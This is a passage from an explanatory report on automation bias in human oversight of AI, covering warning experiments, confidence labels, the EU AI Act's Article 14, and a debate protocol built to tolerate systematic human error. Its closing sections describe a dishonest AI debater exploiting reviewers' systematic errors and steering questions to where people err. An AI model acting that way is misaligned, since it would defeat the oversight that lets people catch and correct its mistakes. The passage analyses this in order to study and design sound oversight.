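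In the first experiment, the group that read about the AI's 20% error rate did significantly better than the group that read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. It also seemed to do better than the group that read the same information stated as accuracy, but that difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that highlighting errors matters, but the evidence that it works better than stating accuracy is weak.

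The same general warning had a significant effect in the second experiment but almost none in the third. In the third, even people who had read the warning made eight times as many errors as people working without the AI. They could clearly do the task, so lack of ability does not explain their errors.

A mistaken belief about the AI's reliability doesn't explain them well either. In the first experiment, the group that had read nothing about the AI's accuracy had followed its mistakes most often, yet afterwards gave the closest estimate of its error rate of the three groups (22%, compared with the true 17%). People can evidently notice that an AI makes mistakes without working out which answers are wrong.

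Where the warnings worked, they did not make people noticeably worse on samples that the AI labelled correctly. This is weak evidence that people got better at telling right labels from wrong ones, because most of those samples were so easy that even a suspicious person would have had little reason to reject the right label.

Vicente and Matute also switched the AI off and gave everyone more samples. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made errors on 24% of the samples with the mix that the AI had got wrong, compared with 15% for people who had read the warning and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that had never had the AI, so Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias. This conclusion is tentative because the warned and unwarned groups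 did not differ significantly.

### Calibrated confidence scores

Reviewers can't tell from a general warning which outputs to check, but a confidence score might help them. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Eight puzzles had labels the researchers called calibrated, meaning high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Seven had miscalibrated labels, meaning the reverse, and five had medium-confidence labels.

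Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label was calibrated, but by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated. Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of mistake as ratios, where 1 means the harmful response was as common as the helpful one. The ratio for abandoning a right answer to follow wrong advice was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. The ratio for keeping a wrong answer and rejecting right advice was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones. Miscalibrated labels therefore increased both over-reliance and under-reliance, but under-reliance much more.

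Calibrated confidence labels help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones, but most of the improvement may come from the AI rather than from people's own checking. Someone who accepted every answer labeled high-confidence and ignored every answer labeled low-confidence, without looking at the puzzle, would show the same pattern. The high and low labels were a good guide on only eight of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, yet people relied on them anyway and seem to have deferred to the AI's stated confidence.

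All the advice in this experiment came with a label, so the experiment can't show whether confidence scores are better than nothing. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Scores are also least useful against the errors an AI makes confidently, which are the ones that most need a human reviewer.

### A legal duty to keep overseers aware

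Article 14(4)(b) of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must supply it in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings.

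The provision does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A broader duty already in force requires companies that provide or use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains.

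These duties make sense if awareness and training can be enough. Vicente and Matute argue that simple reminders can help people decide when to trust their own judgment, but acknowledge that more extensive or noticeable interventions may be necessary. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision worked better than teaching doctors about bias in advance. Even after 20 hours of training, the physicians in Pakistan did not reliably catch ChatGPT's errors, though that trial had no untrained group for comparison.

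Critics object that the law relies on an ability people may not have. Vicente and Matute themselves call people's failure to challenge bad AI decisions a major obstacle to the oversight that lawmakers want. Awareness can help a reviewer who could judge the output but hasn't bothered to, though it does little for one who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a warning leads such a reviewer to reject a tenth of the outputs roughly at random. The reviewer will reject about ten errors and 90 correct outputs.

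Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the provision on legal grounds. It puts the duty on the provider, but the organisation using the system (the "deployer") controls many causes of automation bias, including workload, training and accountability. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement can plausibly be read to include awareness of automation bias, although its text doesn't mention it.

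They also expect some providers to treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The results on warnings suggest that a notice alone would be unreliable. A provider might instead encourage overseers to reject more AI advice, which could harm the people affected if the AI was right.

Enforcement would be difficult too. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful person could have made the same mistake, and for many decisions nobody knows for certain what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research. This would be an improvement, because a regulator could then ask a provider for results from tests with right and wrong outputs, instead of asking whether overseers had read a warning.

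### Procedures that expect human error

A different approach is to accept that reviewers will make systematic mistakes and design the procedure so that those mistakes do less damage. Geoffrey Irving and Benjamin Hilton describe a version of this in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). Irving helped propose debate and was chief scientist at AISI.

In the theory behind debate, a hard question is broken into many smaller ones, and people answer some of them. Asking a question repeatedly averages out random mistakes, but systematic mistakes recur, so a dishonest debater could build a case on them. Hilton and Irving assume that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones.

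They then change the rules of the debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a share ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human's answer with any other. He can therefore defeat Alice's case if it depends on a single human answer, but not if it has separate lines of support spread over more questions than he can mark.

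In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up against any set of errors of that size. People's real mistakes are one such set, so her conclusion doesn't depend on which mistakes they make, and reviewers don't need to become more vigilant.

Bob's rule would be far too large to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether it would reject each question. Testing the copy on sample questions would show whether it rejects more than its allowed share. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Hilton and Irving don't yet know how to avoid this.

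The main difficulty is deciding which questions the human error rate refers to. Suppose one unusual kind of question makes up 1% of those people ordinarily meet, and they get all of these wrong and the rest right. If trained debaters learn to steer 80% of their questions towards that kind, people will be wrong on 80% of what they are asked, and a protocol designed for a 1% error rate will fail. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reason to expect such steering, arguing that optimisation concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

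Researchers could instead measure the error rate on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe those questions, but many have no answer key to show how often people answer them wrongly. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second method would show how much error the system can guard against while still making useful progress, but not how much error people make.

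One commenter points out that guarding against too much error could also make Alice lose when she is right. The answers relevant to any particular statement may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could mark every relevant answer.
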